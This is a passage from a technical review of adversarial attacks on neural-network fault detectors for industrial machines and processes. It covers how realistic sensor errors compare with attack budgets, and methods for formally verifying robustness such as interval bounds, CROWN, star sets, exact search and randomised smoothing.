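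A disturbance can also be confined to a band of frequencies. A window of 2,048 vibration samples, recorded at 48,000 per second, is a sum of sine waves whose frequencies lie 23.4 Hz apart. A disturbance below 1,000 Hz uses only the lowest 42 waves, each with its own size and phase, so with a constant offset it has 85 free numbers instead of 2,048. This limit is realistic for anything that passes through the machine's structure or an analogue filter before it reaches the converter, since both weaken some frequencies far more than others. An attack that alternates in sign from one sample to the next puts its energy near 24,000 Hz, the highest frequency this recording can represent, and a filter in front of the converter would normally remove most of it. The filter does not protect against someone who alters the samples after conversion.

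Some inputs in the usual set cannot occur because they break a relation between channels. Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, monitor a factory fan with seven features, including the peak acceleration, the root-mean-square acceleration (a measure of average vibration strength) and the crest factor, which is the peak divided by the root mean square. With a peak of 6 m/s² and a root mean square of 2 m/s², the crest factor is 3. If the peak rises by 5 per cent while the root mean square stays at 2 m/s², the crest factor must also rise by 5 per cent, but a set that lets each feature vary independently would include an input in which it falls by 5 per cent.

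An engineer can exclude impossible inputs by adding a condition |g(x′)| ≤ τ, where g measures how far the input departs from the relation and τ allows for measurement error. For a storage tank, g could be the inflow minus the outflow minus the rate at which the contents grow. This balance holds only while the tank doesn't leak, whereas the crest factor equals the peak-to-RMS ratio whatever the fan's condition. If the detector is meant to find leaks, excluding every unbalanced input also excludes the inputs that leaks produce.

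### From datasheet to ε

Sensor datasheets state accuracy in physical units. Dividing by the channel's standard deviation in the training data converts it to standardised units:

ε = largest sensor error / training standard deviation.

A temperature channel with a training standard deviation of 2 °C and a sensor accuracy of ±0.5 °C therefore has ε = 0.25. Other errors may add to this, such as up to 0.05 °C from a converter that rounds to the nearest 0.1 °C, and 0.2 °C from a drift of 0.1 °C a year by the end of a two-year calibration interval. The total would then be 0.75 °C, or ε = 0.375. Datasheets also differ in what their percentages refer to. An accuracy of ±0.5 per cent of full scale on a sensor that covers 0 to 200 °C means ±1 °C, or ε = 0.5.

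Each channel needs its own ε, which depends on the plant as well as the sensor. If a controller had held the temperature so steady during the training recordings that its standard deviation was 0.5 °C, the ±0.5 °C sensor would give ε = 1. Tightly controlled quantities therefore have the largest ε. Research papers usually apply one ε to all channels, which does not correspond to any particular set of instruments. An ε of 0.015 was enough for Pozdnyakov and colleagues to degrade their plain network. On the channel with the 2 °C standard deviation, that would be 0.03 °C, about one-seventeenth of the sensor's stated error.

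That comparison makes ordinary sensor error look far more dangerous than it is. Suppose a linear detector has 1,664 weights of size 0.1, with signs that follow no pattern, and ε is 0.25 for every channel. The worst change, computed as for the fast gradient sign method, moves the score by 41.6. If instead all 52 sensors are wrong by the full 0.25, each with a constant offset in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is

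0.25 × 0.1 × √1,664 ≈ 1.

Sensors that work properly are seldom all at the limit of their specification, so the usual effect would be smaller still.

Much of this protection comes from cancellation within each channel, which some detectors lack. If a detector in effect averages each quantity over the window, all 32 weights of a channel have the same sign. A constant offset on one sensor then moves the score by 0.8, the same amount as the worst adversarial change to that channel. Offsets in random directions on all 52 sensors typically move it by 5.8, still about a seventh of the adversarial 41.6. Testing 20 sizes of offset on each of the 52 channels takes only 1,040 runs per window.

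Preprocessing can also remove some errors before they reach the detector. *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, one of the bearing studies below, rescales each window so that its lowest reading becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1. This removes a constant offset and a gain error, which multiplies every reading by the same factor. But it also removes the absolute strength of the vibration, which is a sign of wear.

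### Changing one variable

Ordinary error resembles adversarial error much more closely when only one value can change. The value can only go up or down, so a random error of the right size on the right sensor has an even chance of matching an attacker's change. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, tested the extent to which changing one value is enough to mislead a fault classifier. They considered an intruder who adds a small offset to a single sensor's reading, and they argue that tampering is more likely to affect one sensor than many.

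The researchers' main test used 21 faults and the normal state of the Tennessee Eastman Process, with about 500 samples of each fault. Each sample holds one value per variable and no earlier readings. They scaled all values to between 0 and 1, trained three classifiers on 70 per cent of the data, and attacked the test samples that each classifier had classified correctly. The attack needs only the classifier's outputs. It tries the variables one at a time until a change within the limit produces a wrong class.

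Changing one variable by 10 per cent of its value made the neural network misclassify 36.5 per cent of these samples, and a 20 per cent change made it misclassify 62.6 per cent. The network was only 75.8 per cent accurate on clean data, so these figures imply an accuracy under attack of about 48 per cent for the smaller change and 28 per cent for the larger. A support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, both older methods, withstood the attack somewhat better but were right on fewer than 58 per cent of clean samples.

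A 10 per cent change is close to ordinary sensor error. For a variable in the middle of its range, it is 0.05 of that range. If the range spans six standard deviations, ε = 0.3, compared with 0.25 for the thermometer above. However, an attacker can choose which variable to change, while a random fault may affect any sensor. If a given sample is misclassified only when one particular variable shifts in one direction, an offset on a randomly chosen sensor has about a 1 per cent chance of causing the error. Some faults were much more exposed. Zhuo and colleagues found that, with no limit on the size of the change, an average of 31 variables could each cause a sample of fault 4 to be classified as fault 11.

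The attack was most effective on variables 17 and 48, and the network's loss also changed fastest with those two. An engineer could therefore find the sensitive channels from gradients alone and add a second sensor where one wrong reading does the most harm. The faults easiest to disguise, numbers 15, 16 and 21, were also those the network classified poorly on clean data. As with Chen and Yan's bearing attacks, the success rates count any misclassification as a success, so they do not give the share of faults that the network would miss altogether.

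Zhuo and colleagues also considered how an attack would look to plant operators, who often view high-dimensional process data as points on a two- or three-dimensional plot. When the attack started with the variables that had the least influence on such a plot, altered samples moved an average of 0.0068, down from 0.1095. The measured values still changed, so checking individual sensors might reveal an attack that is not visible on the plot.

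### Imitating another state's frequencies

Engineers have long diagnosed bearings by their vibration frequencies, because a damaged surface produces a characteristic pattern. In the Case Western Reserve recordings, healthy bearings have peaks near 4.2 and 8.4 kHz. *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* shows that faulty signals altered by PGD, an ordinary gradient attack, lack these peaks even when the network labels the signals normal. An engineer who looked at the spectrum might notice that the peaks were missing.

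The study extends projected gradient descent (PGD) so that each step raises the loss and also moves the signal's spectrum away from the average spectrum of its true state and toward that of another state. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network, without access to the target's weights. The experiments used six network types and two sets of recordings. One set came from Case Western Reserve and the other from a new rig with three bearings, where vibration from the neighbouring bearings contaminates the signal.

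In one group of tests, the attacker used the most accurate of the six networks as the substitute and aimed for a chosen state. Results are given as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine missed and false detections. On the Case Western Reserve data, the other five networks still averaged 0.998 under PGD, so it hardly affected them. The frequency attack reduced the average to 0.80. On the new rig, the averages were 0.87 under PGD and 0.64 under the frequency attack. PGD did better in some cases where the substitute closely resembled the target, probably because a change fitted to one network then also works on the other.

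*Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses spectrograms, which record how a signal's frequencies vary over the window. Short segments locate events well in time but separate frequencies poorly, and long segments do the reverse, so the attack combines segments of 128 and 1,024 samples. Across 20 pairings of substitute and target models, it reduced accuracy by an average of 0.41 on the Case Western Reserve data, compared with at most 0.29 for four other attacks. On data from the researchers' own rig, it reduced accuracy by 0.38, compared with at most 0.33 for the others.

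The rig average combines results that vary widely with the choice of substitute. The average was 0.09 when the substitute was a plain fully connected network and 0.53 when it was a temporal convolutional network, a type designed for sequences. An attacker who picked the fully connected network would have achieved little, and a tester who picked it would have wrongly concluded that the detectors were robust.

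Both attacks can alter the signal at any frequency. They use the spectrum only to guide the search within the usual perturbation set, with ε = 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. This ε is 5 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest readings. For 2,048 normally distributed readings, that is about a third of a standard deviation, and it is more for a damaged bearing, whose sharp impacts stretch the range. These studies give good evidence that testing with gradient attacks that ignore frequency overstates a detector's robustness when the attacker has no access to its weights. They do not test whether a shaker, a loose part or a neighbouring machine could produce the same signal.

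### Disturbing a real machine

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues changed the equipment instead of the data, using a centrifugal fan with a 7.5 kW motor at a fibre factory in Xanthi, Greece. They had previously trained detectors to distinguish normal operation from a bearing fault, an unbalanced impeller and a cracked support. During scheduled eight-hour production stops, they made five changes to the fan, then recorded the detectors' outputs without retraining them. The table gives the most frequent outputs of their best detector.

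| Change | Altered the machine itself? | Most frequent output |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved 5 mm and turned about 15° | no | normal 50.4%, cracked support 35.8% |
| Loose bolt at the motor's foot | yes | cracked support 66.9% |
| New bearing on a worn shaft | yes | normal 68.7% |
| Loose bolts on the bearing cap | yes | bearing fault 61.2% |
| Magnet on the impeller | yes | unbalanced impeller 89.3% |

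Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues call all five changes physical adversarial attacks and the resulting outputs misclassifications. That description is hard to accept for the magnet, because a weight on one side of an impeller unbalances it, and the detector reported an unbalanced impeller. The detector also gave the closest available diagnosis most of the time for the loose bearing cap and the loose foot. The researchers chose the changes to reproduce the vibration of faults that had recurred on this equipment, so these outputs are roughly what a good detector should give.

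Their robustness measure has the same problem. It averages, over the five changes, the share of outputs that went to the most frequent class. This detector's average is 67.3 per cent, and a higher number is supposed to mean a more vulnerable model. But a detector that always answered "unbalanced impeller" for the magnet and "normal" for the moved sensor would get the worst possible score on both.

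Two rows show weaknesses in the detector. It reported normal operation more than two-thirds of the time when the shaft was worn, which is a real defect. It also reported a fault in about half of its outputs after the sensor was moved, although the fan had not changed. Both results come from one motor and a single run of each experiment, so the percentages might be quite different on another fan.

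The five changes are better described as new operating conditions than as adversarial examples in the sense used here. Nobody searched for the most damaging change, no ε limited the size of the changes, and in four cases the correct answer changed along with the input. The successful remedy fits this description. After the researchers retrained the final stage on labelled recordings of the five changes, accuracy on a combined set of faults and disturbances reached 96.53 per cent. A proof of local robustness around the old recordings would not have helped unless its perturbation set included the new ones.

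The tilt of a moved sensor could be treated as a perturbation set, though. If a sensor that measures vibration along one axis is tilted by an angle θ, its new reading is cos θ times the vibration along the old axis plus sin θ times the vibration at right angles to it. At 15°, that is 97 per cent of the original signal plus 26 per cent of the sideways one. With recordings in both directions, an engineer could test or verify every angle from 0 to 15°, and θ would be the set's only parameter. The 5 mm shift is harder to treat this way because its effect depends on how the housing vibrates at each point.

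### Does a realistic attacker need small changes?

A sceptic can object that anyone able to alter sensor data has simpler options than an adversarial example. Kim and colleagues assume that the detector runs on a well-protected server and that the attacker enters through the less secure embedded device that forwards the readings. An intruder who controls that device could replace the readings outright, without needing a substitute network or staying within a limit of ε. If the detector itself runs on the embedded device, as it does in the small bearing sensors described earlier, the intruder could suppress the alarm. The sensible protection against such an intruder is to secure the device and authenticate its data, since a more robust network would add very little.

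An attacker has reason to keep changes small when something else is checking the data, such as an operator with a plot, a range limit or a second model, or when the attacker can reach only one sensor. Altered data can make an anomaly detector class a plant intrusion as normal, though *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* points out that too large a change may turn the sample into a truly normal one with no effect on the plant. The situations that favor small changes are narrower than the bearing papers suggest, and none of the attacks described here took place on a working plant with its operators and checks in place.

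A proof of local robustness holds for every input in the perturbation set, whatever caused the perturbation. It therefore covers calibration error, drift and electrical noise, as long as the resulting inputs stay inside the set. For a detector on a pump or a satellite reaction wheel, this coverage is a stronger reason to verify than the threat of an attacker who uses gradients to craft inputs.

The reply also has limits, most obviously that many accidental disturbances are larger than any reasonable ε. Suppose the temperature channel above has a mean of 60 °C, and a broken wire makes it read 0 °C. In standardised units the reading is −30, which is 120 times the ε of 0.25. No useful detector could be robust to changes that large in every channel, because they could make a faulty machine's readings match a healthy one's. A simple range check catches the broken wire, but test recordings have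 to include data from a badly remounted sensor.

The argument from accidents also works better for proofs than for attacks, because a successful attack on the widest set may combine changes in a way that no accident would. After such an attack, an engineer should repeat the search with constant offsets, slow drifts and single faulty channels before deciding to redesign the detector.

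## How robustness is proved

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin from the detector's weights, one window with its correct class, and a description of the perturbation set. Verification methods differ mainly in how far their bound falls short of the true minimum and in how much computation they need.

Most verifiers separately bound the correct class's lead in score over each wrong class. For a Tennessee Eastman detector with 28 faults and a normal state, that makes 28 bounds per window. Ruling out missed faults requires only one, the bound on the true fault's lead over "normal". This test is slightly too strict, because when the true fault's score drops below "normal", another fault class may still score higher than both and keep the alarm on.

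### Interval bounds

The cheapest method replaces every number in the network with a range. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each range as a centre μ and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the new range runs from the ReLU of the lower end to the ReLU of the upper end. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the detector twice.

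Take the toy detector at the faulty reading (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3. Vibration x₁ then lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and temperature x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −0.1 and 1.1. After the ReLUs the smallest possible values are 0.9 and 0, so

m ≥ 0.9 + 0 − 1 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so it does not prove robustness, although the detector is robust here. The bound is too low because the interval calculation ignores that the two ReLU inputs share x₂. It combines the smallest sum, which occurs at x₂ = 0.2, with the smallest difference, which occurs at x₂ = 0.8, but no reading has both temperatures. At this reading, intervals prove robustness only for ε below 0.25. The true limit is 0.5, the distance that DeepFool found.

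The error builds up with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals inside parts of several test networks. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with two such parts, and by up to 792 in a deeper network with three.

Some of this loss is easy to avoid in the last layer. Suppose a fault's score is a + 2 and the score for "normal" is a, where a can be anything from 0 to 5. Bounding the two scores separately allows the fault's lead to be as low as 2 − 5 = −3, but subtracting the formulas first shows that the lead is always 2. Gowal and colleagues combine the final layer's weights in this way before they compute the bound.

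*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes another remedy, which is to split the perturbation set into pieces and bound each piece separately. Splitting the toy example's temperature range at 0.5 gives m ≥ 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1 for the lower half and m ≥ 1.2 + 0 − 1 = 0.2 for the upper half. Both lower bounds are positive, so plain intervals are enough to prove robustness once the range is split.

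Splitting the input ranges works well when the disturbance has few independent variables. To cover a constant offset on any one of 52 sensors, an engineer could cut each offset's range into 1,000 pieces and run 52,000 interval calculations, a modest job for a desktop computer if the network is small. If all 1,664 input values can vary independently, cutting each range in two produces 2¹⁶⁶⁴ pieces.

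### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so the formulas still contain the inputs. It first needs a range from l to u for the ReLU's input z. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always returns z, and if u is at most 0, it always returns zero. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is an unstable ReLU, and there

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1.

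Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built a method called CROWN on such lines. It starts from the formula for the margin at the output and works back to the input. At each ReLU it substitutes the lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the upper line if the coefficient is negative, so the result never exceeds the true margin. What remains at the end is a linear formula a·x + c. Its minimum over the perturbation set around a window x₀ is

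a·x₀ + c − ε Σ|aᵢ|.

In the toy at ε = 0.3, the sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so its ReLU needs no approximation. The other ReLU is unstable, with l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. Choosing λ = 1, which means ReLU(z) ≥ z, gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1 ≥ 0.4.

The temperature cancels out, and the detector is provably robust. The bound also equals the true minimum, which occurs at x₁ = 0.7.

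The bound is −0.1 + 0.5λ, so it depends strongly on λ, and λ = 0 gives no improvement over intervals. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 11/12, which gives a bound of 0.36. CROWN sets λ = 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and λ = 0 otherwise, which leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts every λ by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

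Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 units, against one randomly chosen wrong class per test. CROWN proved robustness up to an average ε of 0.0100, compared with 0.0082 for Fast-Lin, but took 3.6 seconds per image instead of 1.5. For networks with about 12,000 units, it needed around a minute on one processor core. The time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, because CROWN must compute ranges for each hidden layer before it can compute them for the next.

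The healthy reading (0, 0) shows where the method fails. A proof that the toy raises no false alarm needs an upper bound on m below zero. At ε = 0.4 both ReLU inputs lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so each upper line is 0.5(z + 0.8), and together they give

m ≤ x₁ + 0.8 − 1 ≤ 0.2.

The true maximum is −0.2, so the detector is robust, but CROWN cannot prove it. Adjusting λ does not help because the upper line's slope is fixed.

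### Star sets

A star set describes many inputs at once, as a central input plus adjustable amounts of fixed patterns:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ : Cα ≤ d }.

For a constant offset on one sensor, c is the recorded window, and the single pattern v is 1 at that sensor's 32 readings and 0 everywhere else. The only constraint is |α| ≤ ε. A set in which every value varies independently needs 1,664 patterns.

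*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that passes such a set through the network layer by layer. A linear or convolutional layer transforms the centre and each pattern but leaves the constraints unchanged, so this step is exact and fast. At an unstable ReLU, the exact version of the method splits the star in two. In the toy example at (1, 0.5), the second ReLU input is 0.5 + α₁ − α₂, which changes sign where α₂ − α₁ = 0.5. One new star therefore gains the constraint α₂ − α₁ ≤ 0.5, and the other gains α₂ − α₁ ≥ 0.5. The verifier then minimises m over each star using linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear formula under linear constraints. The minimum is 0.4 for both stars.

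With N unstable ReLUs, there may be 2^N stars. To avoid this, the approximate version keeps a single star and adds a variable for the output of each unstable ReLU. Three constraints confine this variable to a triangle: it is at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line from CROWN. The triangle keeps both lower bounds, whereas CROWN uses only one lower line.

The extra precision can make it possible to prove more inputs robust. Tran and colleagues took 100 correctly classified digit images and let the brightest pixels darken. For their largest input sets, they proved 88 images robust on a medium-sized network using star sets, compared with 38 using DeepPoly, another method based on linear relaxation. On a smaller network the counts were 71 and 65. They also report that star sets ran about 17 times faster on their largest network, but they timed their own re-implementation of DeepPoly,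 and the original program might well be faster.

Solving the linear programs takes most of the time. *NNV* (2020), which describes the same group's verification tool, reduces the number needed by first estimating each range from the limits on the α values alone. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) uses this tool and describes a "relaxed" setting, which solves linear programs for only some of the ReLUs and uses looser estimates for the rest. The relaxed star contains the approximate one, which contains the exact one. A proof using any of the three is therefore valid, but only a failure with the exact star shows that the network is not robust.

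Star sets can also represent perturbation sets in which the channels obey a relation. For the storage tank in the previous section, inflow minus outflow must nearly equal the growth in contents. This condition is linear, so it adds two rows to C. The crest factor of the factory fan is a ratio of two features, which linear constraints can only approximate.

### Exact search

Intervals, CROWN and approximate stars are sound but incomplete, so a negative bound leaves the engineer without an answer. Branch and bound makes such a method complete. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard algorithm:

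1. Compute a bound on the margin. If it is positive, this part of the problem is finished.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into one case where its input is positive and one where it is negative.
3. Compute a bound for each case, and split again where necessary.

The detector is robust if every case ends with a positive bound. The search must end, because each split makes one unstable ReLU linear, and once no unstable ReLUs remain, the verifier can compute the minimum exactly.

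At the faulty reading with ε = 0.3, one split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ is enough to prove robustness. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.4. Where x₂ > x₁, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is greater than 2x₁ − 1 and so above 0.4.

Proving the healthy reading robust at ε = 0.4, where CROWN failed, takes two splits. Where x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU returns zero and m is at most −0.2. Where it is positive, the upper bound stays at 0.2, so the search splits this case again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. In both resulting cases, m is linear and at most −0.2. The search computes five bounds, one more than checking all four sign patterns directly, so it saves no work on a problem this small. It can save work on larger problems. If 20 ReLUs are unstable and a bound finishes one branch after five splits, the search skips 2¹⁵, or 32,768, sign patterns.

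In the case x₂ > x₁ above, the condition itself was essential. Minimising x₁ + x₂ − 1 over the whole square gives −0.1, the same as intervals. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that simple splits may fail to improve linear bounds for this reason, because the bounding step treats each ReLU separately and ignores the new condition. The method β-CROWN, which it describes, adds a multiple of the condition to the formula. Where x₁ − x₂ is negative, adding β(x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0 can only lower the margin, so

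m ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1 + β(x₁ − x₂).

At β = 1 the right-hand side is 2x₁ − 1, and the bound rises to 0.4. Gradient ascent tunes β and λ together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that this requires no linear program, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition for neural network verifiers from 2021 to 2024.

Mixed-integer programming hands the same search to a general-purpose solver. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) applies it to power systems, with one yes-or-no variable a for each ReLU. If y is the ReLU's output, the usual constraints are

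y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1.

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. The solver then minimises the margin over all inputs and all choices of a. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that if a could also take values between 0 and 1, these constraints would describe exactly the triangle from the approximate star. It also stresses the value of tight bounds l and u. A ReLU whose input has a known sign needs no variable a, so extra time spent tightening the bounds can save much more time in the solver.

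A satisfiability solver searches the set for an input with m ≤ 0. Any such input is an adversarial example, and if the solver shows that none exists, the detector is robust. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, could take several hours on a network with 300 units. Newer solvers use failed cases to shorten the search. NeuralSAT, for example, records combinations of ReLU signs that cannot occur together and skips every later case that contains one. If two ReLUs can never both be positive, the solver can skip a quarter of all sign patterns.

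Exact search can find errors that a strong attack misses. Gowal and colleagues describe a digit classifier that withstood 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found an altered "eight" within the same ε that the network classified as a "two". Exact search can also resolve cases that approximate methods leave undecided. Tran and colleagues report that, for one set of altered photographs, the exact star method found a counterexample in 68 seconds, while the approximate method returned "unknown" after 64.

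The time exact search needs varies widely. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues ran a mixed-integer verifier on two networks from Boeing. One has eight inputs and 256 hidden ReLUs, and every query took less than a second. The other classifies images and has about 100,000 units. At ε = 0.0001, the verifier proved all 20 test images robust in an average of 42 minutes each, but at ε = 0.001 it timed out after two hours on 12 of them.

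How a tester counts unfinished cases affects the published figure. Gowal and colleagues gave their solver ten minutes per image, then tried a relaxation that needs less computation, and counted the image as not robust if both failed. This keeps certified accuracy a true lower bound. Leaving unfinished cases out of the total would make a detector look better than the evidence supports.

### Lipschitz bounds

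A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin m(x) can change as the input changes. If no input value moves by more than ε, the margin moves by at most Lε, so the detector is robust for every ε below m(x)/L. Calculating L requires only the weights, so the same L applies to every window.

The simplest way to find such a constant is to multiply together one number from each layer. For changes measured by their largest entry, this number is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the layer's weight matrix. In the toy example, the first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its number is 2. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs, so its number is also 2. ReLU never amplifies a change, so L = 2 × 2 = 4. At (1, 0.5), where m = 1, the certified radius is m/L = 0.25.

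The smallest valid constant is the largest sum of the gradient's absolute slopes at any input. In the toy example, the gradient is always (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (0, 0), so this constant is 2 and the radius is 0.5. Multiplying the layers' constants overstates the effect because, like intervals, it assumes that a single disturbance can have its worst effect on both ReLU inputs at once, which no temperature does.

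| Method | Largest ε at faulty reading (1, 0.5) | Largest ε at healthy reading (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product of layer constants | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CROWN | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Smallest Lipschitz constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact search | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If each layer's bound in a ten-layer network were only 1.5 times too large, the final radius would be about 58 times too small. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that such global bounds tend to be very loose on expressive networks. A constant that holds only near one window would be tighter, but computing it exactly is intractable for general networks.

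Unlike the other calculations, a Lipschitz bound lets an embedded detector compute a robustness radius for each new window in service. A verifier such as CROWN proves robustness around recorded test windows, and none of the windows the machine produces in service will match those exactly. With the bound L stored on the chip, the device can find the radius for a new window by dividing the top class's lead by L. This guarantees only that the answer would stay the same within that radius, and the answer itself may be wrong.

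### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new detector out of the old one. The smoothed detector makes many copies of a window, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies each copy, and outputs the most frequent class. Suppose that under this noise the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed detector's answer cannot change unless the window moves by a Euclidean distance of at least

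R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With p_B = 1 − p_A this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance from a linear model's boundary, with 1 − p_A as the error rate. The formulas match because, as the proof shows, the detector whose answer is easiest to change, among all those with the same probabilities at the original window, is linear. The formula therefore holds for any detector, including recurrent ones, and the probabilities alone can never justify a larger radius.

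With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the guarantee depends heavily on how many values change. If all 1,664 values in a Tennessee Eastman window move by the same amount, each can move by only

0.58 / √1,664 ≈ 0.014.

This is slightly less than the 0.015 that Pozdnyakov and colleagues used in their one-step attack. But the same certificate also covers an error of up to 0.10 in any one sensor at all 32 time steps, or up to 0.58 in any single value. Smoothing therefore suits isolated sensor errors much better than disturbances that affect all the sensors at once.

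To cover an error of 0.25 in every value, as for the thermometer in the previous section, R would have to be 10.2. The detector's probabilities are estimated from a sample, so even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the radius at 99.9 per cent confidence is only about 3.8σ. Reaching 10.2 therefore requires σ ≈ 2.7, which is nearly three times the normal variation in each channel.

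Whether a detector could still work under such noise depends on the signal. Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Readings from a slow chemical process may be similarly redundant, and averaging 32 nearly constant readings would reduce the noise from 2.7 to about 0.5. Vibration changes from one sample to the next, so there are fewer similar readings to average.

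The time repeated inference takes is a bigger obstacle on a small device. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, p_A. This took 15 seconds per small photograph on a graphics card. The most accurate bearing network of Garavagno and colleagues needs 0.625 seconds per window on its sensor chip, so 100,000 copies would take more than 17 hours. Proving p_A ≥ 0.99 at 99.9 per cent confidence would take at least 688 copies, or about seven minutes, even if the network put every copy in the same class.

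An engineer can do this estimation on a workstation before deployment, but the certificate applies only to the smoothed detector, so the device has to run that version in service. Making a prediction without computing a radius takes fewer copies. With 100 copies, the bearing chip would take about a minute per answer.

With so few copies, the vote is sometimes too close to decide the result, and the procedure abstains. In one of Cohen and colleagues' tests on photographs, this happened for 12 per cent of inputs with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can also push a window toward a close vote. The fault detector's designer must decide whether an abstention triggers the alarm, which adds false alarms, or counts as normal, which adds missed faults.

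### What makes a proof hard

Whether a proof succeeds depends largely on the number of unstable ReLUs, those whose input can change sign under an allowed perturbation. This number rises quickly with the length of the window. Consider a first-layer unit with d weights of equal size w and random signs. On standardised data its input has a typical size of w√d, and the worst perturbation can move it by εwd, which is larger by a factor of ε√d. For ε = 0.015 and one time step of 52 readings, this factor is 0.11, and about 9 per cent of such units would be unstable. For the full window of 1,664 values it is 0.61, and about 46 per cent would be unstable. A proof for a layer of 100 units might then have to rule out about 2⁴⁶, or 70 trillion, sign patterns in the worst case. At ε = 0.25 nearly every unit would be unstable.

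Convolutional detectors have an advantage in the first layer, because each unit there reads only a few neighbouring samples. The advantage shrinks in later layers, where each unit depends on a longer stretch of the signal.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set matters more than anything else, and that all methods, including their own, handle large networks only when this set is small. They verified two large photograph classifiers, VGG16 and VGG19, but only for inputs on a short line between a photograph and an adversarial version of it, described by a single number that varied by at most 0.0000002.

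A constant offset on one sensor also has only one free parameter. As the offset grows, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes linearly, so it crosses zero at most once. A first layer of 100 ReLUs therefore passes through at most 101 sign patterns, and an exact method can check them all. Later layers add more patterns, but usually far fewer than the worst case. Robustness to the realistic disturbances in the previous section is therefore often much easier to verify than robustness to the usual set, in which every input value varies independently.

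Recurrent layers, which many detectors use to process sequences, are harder to verify. A recurrent layer applies the same weights at every time step and feeds its output back as an input, so a window of 32 steps behaves like a network with 32 layers. If each step widened the ranges by a factor of 1.2, they would end up about 340 times as wide.

These layers also tend to use smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid instead of ReLU. CROWN bounds them with tangents and chords, which Zhang and colleagues found adds about 20 per cent to the computing time. On a three-layer digit classifier, the average ε they could prove was 0.012 with tanh and 0.026 with ReLU, but the two networks were trained separately, which may explain part of the difference. Splitting also helps less, because no finite number of splits makes a smooth curve exactly linear.

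A sigmoid at the end of a network causes no such trouble. One of the Boeing networks outputs a collision probability and reacts when it exceeds 0.75. Kouvaros and colleagues removed the final sigmoid and compared its input with the equivalent threshold, ln 3 (about 1.10).

The commonly used long short-term memory (LSTM) layer presents another difficulty because it multiplies two varying quantities. Suppose a gate g lies between 0 and 1 and a stored value s lies between −1 and 1. The best linear lower bounds on their product are −g and s + g − 1. At g = 0.5 and s = 0, the product is 0, but both bounds give −0.5. If this kind of error occurs for every unit at each of 32 steps, the bounds may soon become too loose to be useful.

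### Advances in 2025 and 2026

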